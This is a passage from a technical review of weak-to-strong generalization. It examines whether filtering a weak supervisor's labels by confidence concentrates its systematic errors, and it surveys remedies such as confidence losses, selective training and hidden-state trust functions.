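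Hard items also mattered when Burns and colleagues trained on true labels, which ruled out interference from label errors. Their chess models, trained only on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but did not improve on the hardest puzzles, those rated above 2000.

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined an item's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that, along with every larger model, answered it correctly. Training on harder items generally helped, but smaller models lost accuracy when the items were too hard for them to fit. This agrees with the chess control above, in which easier puzzles helped only the smaller students.

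The harm from losing hard items depends on how difficulty is measured. Burns and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions and rank them by difficulty. Students trained on true labels for the 30% or 50% it ranked easiest did very well. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though the extra context can make them easier for a small model. If the ratings were inaccurate, some hard questions would have remained in the "easy" sets and made the results look better.

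### Bringing back the hard questions

The largest gains from filtering are in mathematics. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sampled ten worked solutions to each problem from the weak supervisor and measured confidence as the share that reached the most common answer. They finetuned a much larger model on the supervisor's solutions to the problems that scored above a threshold. They then had the finetuned model answer each discarded problem ten times, added its most consistent answers to the training set, and trained the original large model again.

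| Supervisor → student, test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered, with relabelled problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B → 70B, GSM8K | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3 8B → 70B, MATH | about 23.2% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B → 67B, GSM8K | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B → 67B, MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% |

The paper reports 18.2% for the unfiltered Llama student on MATH, but its PGR figures imply 23.2%, which is the value shown here.

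Filtering raised accuracy by 4 to 11 points, even though it left the students with fewer training examples. Majority voting may account for part of this gain, because the filtered labels were majority answers from ten attempts, while Shi and colleagues describe the unfiltered baseline only as training on the weak model's answers. Voting improves labels even when none are discarded. The paper also reports results at the best threshold, which varied between tasks and which a developer could not identify without true labels.

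A stricter threshold always made the labels more accurate, but the students improved only up to a point. Shi and colleagues attribute the later decline in student performance to the loss of hard and unusual problems. As the threshold rose to 100% agreement, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.79% to 4.31%. The decline is less clear in their figures for individual thresholds. On GSM8K, the Llama student scored 79.0% at a threshold of 50%, 80.1% at 60%, 80.3% at 70% and 80.1% at 80%, so the final drop is about three questions.

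The second stage partly supports their explanation. Restoring discarded problems with the student's consistent answers raised GSM8K accuracy at all four thresholds, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Restoring them with all the student's answers gave no gain at one threshold and lowered accuracy at the other three, by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The discarded problems were useful, but only with sufficiently reliable labels. Most of the total improvement came from the first stage, so in these experiments the benefit of filtering outweighed the harm from losing hard problems.

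### What student accuracy can reveal about the errors

The label measurements support the conclusion that weak models make many of their natural errors with low confidence. Guo and Yang found more errors when entropy was higher, Shi and colleagues found fewer when agreement was higher, and the labels in Burns and colleagues' trial were typically well calibrated, none of which would be true if the errors were random flips.

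The low-confidence errors that a filter removes can be diffuse or systematic, and the errors it keeps can be isolated or systematic. Student accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases because several effects can produce the same accuracy. Suppose a student scores 84% whether it is trained on randomly selected labels or on the same number of filtered labels. The table gives four possible explanations, with invented numbers.

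| What the filter did | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| Removed diffuse errors that the student was already averaging out | None |
| Removed diffuse errors that were slowing the student's learning, along with many hard questions | +2 points from cleaner labels, −2 from easier questions |
| Kept most of the systematic errors, which the student learned from either selection | None |
| Removed systematic errors made with low confidence, but left the confident ones a larger share of the labels | +3 points from the errors removed, −3 from those that remained |

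The near-zero differences in the world-knowledge results fit all four. A gain is ambiguous too, because the filter could have removed diffuse errors that a student with little data could not average out, removed systematic errors the supervisor was unsure about, or chosen questions better suited to the student.

In Shi and colleagues' experiments on MATH, students trained on filtered weak labels scored above the same models trained on true labels, with PGRs of 1.13 and 1.20. The true labels contained no supervisor errors, so the weak labels must have had some advantage other than correctness. The supervisors' worked solutions may have been easier to learn from than the dataset's own.

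The OpenBookQA result is more suggestive because the student ended up well below its untrained accuracy, and filtering by internal confidence barely helped. Confident systematic errors would produce this result, but so would a confidence score that ranked the labels poorly in general. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter would need to know which wrong labels passed the filter and how the student later answered similar questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the accuracy of the selected labels only for their trust function, so we don't even know how many errors passed their confidence filters.

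## Does filtering make the student copy more of the confident mistakes?

The claim that filtering "concentrates" systematic errors can mean three things: that they become a larger share of the remaining errors, that they become a larger share of all the remaining labels, or that the trained student repeats them more often. Arithmetic is enough to settle the first two, but the third needs an experiment.

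Filtering can make systematic errors a larger share of the wrong labels but a smaller share of all labels. Suppose the filter keeps 50% of all labels, 20% of wrong labels and 40% of systematic errors. Systematic errors then double as a share of the wrong labels but fall by a fifth as a share of all labels. Both shares rise in the earlier worked example, where 90% of systematic errors pass the filter.

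### From denser errors to more copying

Even a large rise in density may leave the student's answers unchanged. Suppose the student gives every item in a group of similar items the group's most common label, and the filter keeps 90% of the group's wrong labels and 60% of its right ones.

| Wrong labels in the group before filtering | After filtering | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | The right answer, with or without the filter |
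| 45% | 55% | The right answer without the filter, the wrong one with it |
| 62.5% | 71% | The wrong answer, with or without the filter |

At these keep rates, the filter changes the student's answer only in groups where between 40% and 50% of the labels were wrong before filtering. The student avoids the error below that range and copies it above that range, with or without the filter. Real students change more gradually, and one that doesn't treat these items as a separate group may even see a lower error rate after filtering.

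No published weak-to-strong experiment appears to have compared copy rates with and without a confidence filter, but two studies each contain half of the comparison. Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with the supervisor on items it got wrong, both under naive finetuning and with their confidence loss. The confidence loss reduced students' overall agreement with the supervisor, mainly because they copied fewer of its mistakes. In a few settings, students' agreement with the supervisor was lower than their accuracy. A change in training can therefore strongly affect copying, but this comparison did not include a filter.

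Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared filtered labels with randomly selected ones, but in their main results they report accuracy rather than how often the student copied the supervisor's mistakes. They warn that automated selection could amplify biases in the supervisor's internal representations, and leave the question to future work.

### Selection when errors depend on the input

Research on noisy labels offers indirect evidence from a related filter, *small-loss selection*, which uses the student's confidence in a label instead of the supervisor's. At each stage of training, the method keeps the labels with the smallest loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student currently gives the label. A label with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with probability 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. The method relies on the fact that networks tend to learn simple, general patterns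 before they memorise exceptions.

Small-loss selection suits random flips, because a student that has learned the general pattern gives the flipped labels a high loss. A systematic error can reverse this. In the worked example, 62.5% of the wrong answers that repeat a technical word have the wrong label. A student that has learned this proportion gives the wrong labels a loss of 0.47 and the right ones a loss of 0.98. Among these answers, the method would discard the right labels first, and the student would then train on a set with a larger share of wrong labels.

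Song and colleagues report in their survey that incorrect selections accumulate in this way, especially when the data contain many ambiguous classes. They also show that the method works poorly when correct and incorrect labels have overlapping losses. Their example uses class-dependent noise, so it is only partial evidence about systematic errors.

Correctly labelled examples can also have large losses. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained a network on handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. Early in training, the network gave large losses to correctly labelled images of the rare digits and so did not select them. If correct labels are rare within a group, selection may remove them along with the mistakes, leaving less evidence against those mistakes that remain.

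Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, compared uniform noise with noise that depended on the image, with 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong in both cases. By the end of standard training, the network had fitted the errors, so the losses no longer separated right from wrong labels well. Image-dependent noise made this overfitting more likely. They conclude that small-loss selection works well only when the noise does not depend on the item.

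Their alternative, a *sample sieve*, keeps an example if the loss on its recorded label is lower than the average loss over all K possible labels. With two possible labels, this means keeping a label if the student gives it a probability above one half. They prove that the sieve never discards a correct label to which the student gives a probability above 1/K, because such a label has a loss below ln K, while the average loss is at least ln K whatever the student predicts.

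The technical-word group doesn't meet this condition. A student that gives the wrong answer a probability of 62.5% gives the true one 37.5%, so the sieve would keep all 500 wrong labels and discard all 300 right ones. Cheng and colleagues also add a term to the training loss that pushes the student towards confident predictions. This term helps when the right label is the most common one among similar items, but it would probably reinforce the mistake when a wrong label is the most common.

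Even when people make many labelling errors, the right label can still be the most common. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, used CIFAR-10 labels from online workers, 40.2% of which were wrong. Early in training, the network's confidence rose fastest for the true class, even on mislabelled images. It rose fastest for the wrong label only later. Pan and colleagues limit their analysis to data in which the true class is the most likely label, so the result doesn't cover a group in which most labels are wrong.

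These studies make concentration plausible, but a confidence filter in weak-to-strong training works differently. The supervisor's scores are fixed before training, so the filter does not discard more of the labels that contradict a mistake as the student starts to learn it. A pretrained student may also favour the right answer from the start, whereas Pan and colleagues' explanation begins with a randomly initialised network. Both differences should weaken concentration. But small-loss selection can reject the supervisor's confident mistakes when the student predicts the right answer, whereas a threshold on the supervisor's own confidence keeps them.

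### Confirmation bias

Semi-supervised learning has a stronger feedback loop. The model trains on a few true labels and on *pseudo-labels*, which are its own predictions for unlabelled items. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) defines *confirmation bias* as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. For example, if the confidence threshold is 0.95 and the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.96, it trains on that label, becomes more confident in it and selects it again in the next round.

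*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the usual view, that confidence filtering reduces this bias by excluding unreliable labels. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) says that thresholds work in practice but calls their theoretical justification heuristic. It also derives the bias that a threshold causes when someone uses the resulting labels to estimate a regression coefficient.

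A threshold doesn't remove confirmation bias entirely. According to *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2021), false pseudo-labels still easily confuse models trained with the standard loss and a high threshold, so they perform poorly on data with many classes. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) tested FlexMatch, which adapts its confidence threshold to each class. The accuracy of its final pseudo-labels dropped abruptly as the number of true labels fell.

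Neither result shows that the filter increased copying. With fewer true labels, FlexMatch starts from a less accurate model, so its pseudo-labels would probably get worse even without a threshold. Separating the effect of the filter from the effect of having fewer labels would require a comparison with an unfiltered run.

A self-trained model can also represent all of its own errors, since it produced them, and it can become more confident in them each round. An ordinary weak supervisor, by contrast, stays fixed, and its student has knowledge the supervisor lacks. On the other hand, semi-supervised learning has true labels that can correct the model. The 2019 study reduced confirmation bias by requiring a minimum number of true labels in every training batch, a protection that naive weak-to-strong finetuning lacks.

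Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested a closer analogue, a chain of chess models in which each student labelled puzzles for a larger one. Even without a filter, the chain did slightly better than training directly on the smallest model's labels. Qwen3-4B scored 30.1% instead of 27.0%, and Qwen3-14B scored 39.1% instead of 38.1%. Errors did not build up enough to lower accuracy, perhaps because each student was more capable than its supervisor. The comparison didn't include a chain with a confidence filter, so it doesn't show whether filtering at each step would preserve confident mistakes.

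### When confident labels are trustworthy

The best contrary evidence comes from CW-BASS v2, Tarubinga's system for labelling each pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it shows. The labeller builds on DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels, and its weights are a moving average of the student's. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the labeller gave 97.8% of pixels a confidence of at least 0.95, and 98.5% of those labels were right.

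Low confidence was a strong sign of error. A threshold of 0.95 let through 63% of the labeller's errors, compared with 99.9% for a looser threshold of about 0.33. These figures imply that roughly 39% of the labels below 0.95 were wrong, compared with 1.5% of those above it. But so few pixels fell below 0.95 that most of the errors were still above it.

Strict filtering also produced the best students on average. Scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. Over three runs, the 0.95 threshold averaged 86.2, while five rules that adapt the threshold averaged 79.4 to 84.4. In one matched run, a rule that lowered the threshold for difficult classes scored 21 points below strict filtering on sofas and 18 below on chairs. This suggests the student had learned low-confidence errors that a strict filter would have removed. However, the strict runs also used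 a different training loss, and Tarubinga describes the comparison as between whole training recipes.

The result reversed on ADE20K, which has 150 classes and about one wrong label in every nine confident ones. A looser rule beat the strict threshold by 1.5 points with one version of DINOv2 and by 0.7 with a smaller one, in a single run each. Tarubinga argues that the looser rule softens the effect of confident errors because it weights each label by its confidence. But in these runs the weight equals the confidence, so an error with a confidence of 0.95 or more still gets at least 95% of full weight. The extra labels may matter more, either because they contradict some of the confident mistakes or because they cover more of each image. If they contradict the mistakes, the result would be weak evidence of concentration.

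Tarubinga proposes a rule for telling the two situations apart. The developer measures the accuracy of the confident labels on held-out data with true labels, and filters strictly only if that accuracy is at least as high as the threshold. The rule made the right choice for all six labellers tested, but the labellers came from only three datasets, and Tarubinga applied the rule after training had finished.

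Confident labels should be trustworthy when the supervisor is accurate on new items and unsure about most of the items it gets wrong. A well-calibrated weak supervisor could pass Tarubinga's test, but the test uses an average, which can hide a small group of items with mostly wrong labels. The test also checks only the labels, not what the student learns from them.

### A test that could decide the matter

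To test this directly, an experimenter could train copies of one student on label sets that differ only in the kind of error and the method of selection. The 10,000 science items in the worked example would be enough to start with. Every set should have the same error rate as the natural supervisor, assumed here to be 20%.

| Kind of error | How to create it | Expected effect of the confidence filter on copying |
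|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Reverse 20% of the true labels by chance and leave the supervisor's scores unchanged | None, except through the choice of easier items |
| Diffuse errors | Reverse half of the true labels, by chance, among the 40% of items on which the supervisor is least sure | Less copying, or no change if the student already averages out the errors |
| Confident systematic errors | Train the supervisor on data in which a misleading cue usually accompanies one label | More copying, if concentration matters |
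| Natural errors | Use the labels of an ordinary weak supervisor | Unknown |

The experimenter would train the student on four selections from each set:

- all the labels;
- the labels that pass the confidence filter;
- a size-matched control;
- an *oracle filter*, which uses the true labels to keep an equally large set with no errors.

Xia and colleagues used a similar grid, with five kinds of noise at rates of 20% and 40%, to compare methods of small-loss selection. The test proposed here would instead filter by the supervisor's confidence, and would measure how often the student copies the supervisor's mistakes as well as how accurate the student is.

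The oracle filter gives a baseline for the copy rate. When there are only two possible labels, a student can make the same mistakes as the supervisor without having seen a wrong label. If a student trained on the oracle's selection makes 15% of the supervisor's mistakes, a copy rate of 20% after confidence filtering is weak evidence of imitation.

Another useful condition would keep the filtered items but replace their wrong labels with true ones, so that any difference in copying would come from the wrong labels rather than the choice of items. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did this with the chess puzzles selected by their trust function. Replacing 4.7% of the labels lowered student accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and a chess engine often rated the supervisor's moves that had been marked wrong above the dataset's answers. A test of copying therefore needs questions with only one right answer, or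 it may count good answers as mistakes.

The average copy rate could hide the effect. In an invented example, the supervisor makes 2,000 mistakes on held-out items, 1,500 with low confidence and 500 with high confidence.

| Supervisor's confidence in the mistake | Copy rate, size-matched control | Copy rate, confidence filter |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1,500 items) | 30% | 10% |
| High (500 items) | 70% | 85% |
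| All mistakes | 40% | 29% |

The filter would reduce copying overall but increase it on the confident mistakes, so the experimenter should report the copy rate separately for several levels of supervisor confidence. The experimenter should also test the student on new questions that contain the misleading cue, to see whether it has learned the rule behind the errors or only memorised the labels. Some of these questions should have the cue pointing to the right answer, because a student that has just become less accurate would do worse on those too.

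The evidence for concentration would be strong if the filtered student copied more confident mistakes than the size-matched control and made more errors of the same kind on the new questions. The increase should disappear when true labels replace the wrong ones in the filtered set. It should also be much smaller with random flips, where the filter changes which items are kept but not the error rate. The problem would matter in practice if natural errors showed the same increase. If only the constructed errors did, its practical importance would depend on how often real supervisors make such mistakes.

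Finding no increase would count against concentration only if the student had been able to copy noticeably more of the confident mistakes. A student that already copies 95% of them cannot. The experimenter should therefore test a range of shares of wrong labels in the group with the cue, including shares just below one half, where filtering is most likely to make the student switch to the wrong rule. If copying stayed the same or fell there, over enough runs to rule out a meaningful increase, that would refute concentration for that student and task.

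Each condition needs several runs. Tarubinga's three runs with the strict threshold scored 87.4, 84.1 and 87.1. This 3.3-point spread is larger than the threshold's average lead over the next-best rule, which was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

The student must also train for the same number of updates in every condition. The filter in the worked example removes almost half of the labels, so one pass through the kept labels gives the student about half as many updates as one pass through the full set. Students often fit wrong labels only later in training, so a filtered student could copy fewer mistakes just because it trained for less time.

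The stopping point can change the comparison even between students trained on the same data. Two of Tarubinga's threshold rules reached the same best score of 84.1, but one had lost 0.7 points by the end of its run and the other had lost 6.1. The experimenter should train every student for the same number of updates, measure copying at the same points, and avoid using true labels to choose where to stop.

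The filtered set and the size-matched control should also be equally difficult. Otherwise the student may do worse on hard questions because the filter tends to keep easier items, and those extra errors would look like copying. The measure of difficulty should not depend on the supervisor's confidence. One option is the share of separate models, trained on true labels, that answer each item correctly. The student's own loss would be a poor substitute, since Pan and colleagues found that some correctly labelled images of dogs had losses as high as those of mislabelled cats.

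## What can be done when the supervisor is confidently wrong?

To catch a confident mistake, a developer needs information beyond the supervisor's own score. This information can come from the student, a limited number of true labels, or another supervisor. Each source catches some confident systematic errors and misses others.

### Letting the student disagree

A pretrained student may know the right answer before it sees any weak labels. Burns and colleagues designed the *auxiliary confidence loss* to preserve this knowledge by training the student partly on its own predictions. For a task with two possible labels, the loss on an item x is

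L(x) = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the probability the student currently assigns to "correct", and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The formula is equivalent to training the student on one mixed target, (1 − α) f_w(x) + α f̂_t(x).

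Suppose the supervisor labels a wrong science answer "correct" with probability 0.95, and t is one half. The table shows the mixed target at α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students.

| Supervisor's probability of "correct" | Student's probability of "correct" | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.24 | The student keeps the right answer |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.99 | The student becomes surer of the mistake than the supervisor was |
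| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.76 | The student overrides a right label |

The loss can therefore overrule even a very confident supervisor, but it helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

It also depends on timing. The weight α starts at zero and rises to its full value over the first fifth of training. In the first row, the target doesn't fall below one half until α reaches 0.47, about 13% of the way through training. If the student learns the mistake before then, the loss will reinforce it.

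With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. Burns and colleagues set the threshold t so that exactly half of each batch rounds to "correct", which matches the balance of their datasets. This usually made little difference and is practical only with few classes.

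### Asking whether the student knows the answer

The confidence loss gives the student's opinion the same weight on every item. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead estimate where that opinion is reliable. They call the estimate P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer, and use it in four steps:

1. The student answers questions from another dataset that has true labels, and the experimenters mark each question by whether its answer was right.
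2. The student learns to predict this mark from the question.
3. On the new task, the student trains on its own label wherever P(IK) is above 0.8, and on the weak label elsewhere.
4. The method moves each remaining weak label slightly towards the labels of similar items, with a weight of 0.9 on the original label and 0.1 on the others.

Step 3 does not use the supervisor's confidence, so the method can replace high-confidence mistakes as easily as low-confidence ones. The table gives test accuracy for a 14-billion-parameter student, Qwen-14B. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA tests commonsense reading comprehension.

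| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Selective training | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
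| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

Selective training did best in all six cases, though its margin over the best alternative loss was sometimes tiny (0.06 points on BoolQ with the Qwen supervisor). Replacing weak labels explains only part of the gain. When Lang, Huang and Li removed the P(IK) component, the student with the Qwen supervisor kept more than half of its improvement over naive finetuning on SciQ and BoolQ, but the improvement disappeared on CosmosQA.

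In the printed examples, three science items with a P(IK) of 99.6% all pair a question with a right answer. Three items with a P(IK) of about 13% all propose a wrong one, such as "acid snow" for what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain. Six examples are too few to show whether this pattern is general. If it is, the student would rely on the supervisor mainly when the proposed answer is wrong. The technical-word errors in the worked example occur on such items, so the method might miss them.

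### Supervision under a misleading cue

The technical word is an example of a *spurious correlation*, a cue that usually goes with one label but doesn't determine it. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what a student learns from a supervisor when such correlations are present. Its *minority group* consists of the items for which the cue points to the wrong label. In photographs of birds, for example, waterbirds usually appear against water, so a waterbird on land belongs to the minority.

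The size of this group matters in two places. Let η_ℓ be its share of the labelled data that trained the supervisor, and η_u its share of the unlabelled data that the supervisor then labels for the student. The analysis uses linear models that predict a number. In the simplest case, the two models represent the cue in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of weak labels. Their squared errors are then proportional to

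supervisor: p + M (η_t − η_ℓ)²

student: 1 + M (η_u − η_ℓ)²

where η_t is the minority share in the test data, M measures how far apart the two groups are, and p is a number of at least 2 that grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of the cue.

The supervisor's errors largely average out over the mix of groups it trained on, but less so over a different mix, much as a fitted line is most reliable near the average of its data. A student that doesn't share the supervisor's representation of the cue learns an average over the unlabelled data, so it does best when that data has the same mix of groups as the supervisor's training data.

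Suppose p = 2, M = 20, and half of the test items are in the minority. If the supervisor trained on data with a 40% minority, its error is 2 + 20 × 0.01 = 2.2. The student's error is 1 if the unlabelled data also has a 40% minority, but rises to 1 + 20 × 0.09 = 2.8 if the minority is only 10%. In the second case, the student is worse than its supervisor, and more weak labels won't change that.

More balanced unlabelled data can reduce the student's advantage over the supervisor. If the supervisor trained on data with a 5% minority, its error is 6.05. The student's error is 1 when the unlabelled data also have a 5% minority, but 5.05 when they are evenly balanced.

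Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. They paired five pretrained vision models as supervisors and students, training only the final classification layer of each. On Waterbirds, the bird dataset, raising the minority share of the unlabelled data increased the student's gain in average accuracy for all ten pairs when the supervisor had trained on balanced data. When the supervisor had trained on the original data, with a 5% minority, raising the share from 5% to 50% reduced the gain for seven of the ten.

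This theory doesn't cover confidence thresholds, but it implies that a threshold can help or hurt by changing η_u. Suppose the unlabelled data are evenly balanced and the filter keeps 80% of majority items and 20% of minority ones. The minority share then falls from 50% to 20%, which is closer to the training data of a supervisor that saw 5% minority items, but further from that of a supervisor trained on a balanced set.

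However, the supervisor in this theory errs only because its labelled sample is limited and noisy. With unlimited data it would learn the true rule. The theory therefore doesn't cover a supervisor whose errors would persist however many labelled examples it was trained on.

### Retraining on what the student is sure of

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing who or what is in the minority group. After ordinary training on weak labels, they select the items on which the student is most confident, and train it again on the weak labels of those items. The retraining uses *generalised cross-entropy*:

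loss = (1 − P^q) / q

where P is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, and q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger q, each label's influence on training is P^q times its usual influence. With q = 0.7, a weak label to which the student gives a probability of 0.95 keeps 96% of its influence, while one to which the student gives 0.05 keeps only 12%. The student can therefore largely ignore a label that it confidently rejects, however sure the supervisor was.

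The table shows the average relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a rise from 50% to 55% accuracy counts as 10%. In BFFHQ, a set of face photographs, age and gender are correlated. In ImageNet-9, the background is a cue to the object. "Skewed" data have each dataset's original minority share, which is 5% for Waterbirds, 0.5% for BFFHQ and zero for ImageNet-9.

| Dataset | Measure | Supervisor's data balanced, unlabelled data skewed | Supervisor's data skewed, unlabelled data balanced |
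|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average accuracy | 6.3% | 7.7% |
| | Worst group | 10.1% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | Average accuracy | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| | Worst group | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet-9 | Average accuracy | 12.2% | 11.2% |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, which also included a fourth dataset of cats and dogs. On Waterbirds, the method's relative improvement in average accuracy was 5 to 6 percentage points higher than that of the auxiliary confidence loss.

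When the supervisor's data were skewed and the unlabelled data were balanced, the student's most confident items came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all of them had correct weak labels. Keeping only these items therefore removed most minority items along with the mislabelled ones. This brought the retraining data closer to the supervisor's mix, which should help, according to the theory. On Waterbirds, selecting confident items added 8.6 points to worst-group accuracy in this setting, and changing the loss added 2.4.

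The result is evidence that selecting by confidence doesn't always concentrate systematic errors, but the selection used the student's confidence. That confidence was low on the minority items, so the filter excluded the errors on them. A student that had fully learned the technical-word rule would have high confidence in its mistakes, and the filter would keep them.

The benefit may not carry over to language models either. Burns and colleagues tried generalised cross-entropy without the selection step in preliminary tests and found no improvement. Developers also need to tune q and the number of items to keep. Liu and colleagues set aside some balanced data with true labels for validation where they needed it, but a developer may have none.

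### Mistakes that the student shares

The confidence loss, selective training and retraining on confident items all fail if the student shares its supervisor's misconception, because its agreement then looks like confirmation. Suppose the student labels the items before it sees any weak labels. If there are two possible labels, either the student or the supervisor must be right whenever they disagree, but even a perfect rule for choosing between them would leave every mistake they share.

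If the student and supervisor make mistakes independently, they share about 300 errors (15% of 2,000). If the student also relies on the supervisor's misleading cues, they might share 1,200. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much the student could correct.

Evidence on this overlap is still limited. Li and Cai cite *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) for the finding that weak-to-strong gains depend on how well the supervisor and student complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. Similarly, in the theory of Liu and colleagues, gains are larger when the two models represent a misleading cue differently. But neither result shows what share of a supervisor's confident systematic errors a strong student would already make. When people are the supervisors, a student pretrained on human writing may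 have picked up some of their misconceptions.

### Predicting mistakes from hidden states

Developers can use true labels to find mistakes that the supervisor and student share. They may have no true labels for the new task but plenty for an older, similar one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use labels from the older task to train their *neural trust function*.

The supervisor first answers questions from the older dataset, and the experimenters mark each answer as right or wrong. The trust function learns to predict these marks from the supervisor's *hidden state*, the list of numbers it computes internally at the last token of its answer. The trust function then scores the supervisor's answers on the new dataset, and the student trains on those with the highest scores. This adds little computation because the supervisor already produces the hidden states when it answers.

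A hidden state can contain signs of an error that the output probability doesn't show. If the supervisor got many of the older questions wrong because it relied on a technical word, the trust function could learn what the hidden state looks like when that happens. It could then reject such an answer even when the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.95. If the older questions include no such mistakes, the trust function has no examples to learn from, and the misconception may look the same as knowledge.

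For world-knowledge questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice benchmarks. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, 98% of the selected labels were correct, although the supervisor was only 52.6% accurate on the test questions. If its accuracy was similar on the training questions, at most about 2% of its wrong labels were selected. The table compares students trained on equal numbers of labels.

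| World-knowledge student | Random selection | Two supervisors agree | Trust function | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Supervisor OLMo2-1B* | | | | |
| OLMo2-1B | 49.0% | 49.2% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 69.3% | 70.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 76.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| *Supervisor Qwen3-0.6B* | | | | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74.0% | 74.1% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
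| Qwen3-4B | 78.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Selecting examples with the trust function beat random selection for every student, while selecting them by the supervisor's plain confidence had made almost no difference on these questions. In six of the eight cases, the student was either statistically indistinguishable from one trained on true labels or significantly better than it.

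Results in mathematics were more modest. After training on competition problems, the trust function selected labels for harder olympiad problems, and 69% of those labels were correct. Students trained on them scored 0.6 to 2.4 points higher than students trained on randomly selected labels, and 0.8 to 1.0 points lower than students trained on the true answers.

In chess, the trust function was trained on other puzzles from the same collection. With it, Qwen3-14B reached 44.1%, compared with 39.9% when trained on the dataset's own answers. When the chain of chess models used trust functions, the same model reached 48.2%. The supervisor's plain confidence did slightly better than the trust function for one student, Qwen3-4B (36.9% against 35.4%).

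Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that a trust function transferred well between multiple-choice benchmarks but less well when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. They conclude that what it learns is partly specific to the format. This matters for tasks that people can't yet check, because there may be no older labelled task in the same format to learn from.

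The paper doesn't report which kinds of mistakes the trust function catches. The 2% of wrong labels it selected on world-knowledge questions could be scattered or could come from one misconception that it failed to detect.

### Choosing a threshold with true labels

A developer with some true labels for the new task can also use them to set the threshold. The share of wrong labels in a small sample may be too low by luck, so the developer adds a safety margin. Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can fall from the true average:

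upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of checked labels that pass the threshold, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The developer then uses the loosest threshold whose upper limit stays within the target.

With 500 checked labels above the threshold and δ = 5%, the margin is √(2.996 / 1,000) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points. To keep the error rate at 10% or less, the developer can accept an observed rate of at most 4.5%, which means at most 22 wrong labels among the 500.

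| Checked labels above the threshold | Margin | Highest observed error rate for a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 points | None is low enough |
| 200 | 8.7 points | 1.3% |
| 500 | 5.5 points | 4.5% |
| 2,000 | 2.7 points | 7.3% |

Labels below the threshold don't count towards n. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' example, the target was also 10%. The rule chose a threshold that kept 16.1% of the labels, and the error rate among those labels stayed below 10%. At that keep rate, a developer would need to check about 3,100 labels to have 500 above the threshold.

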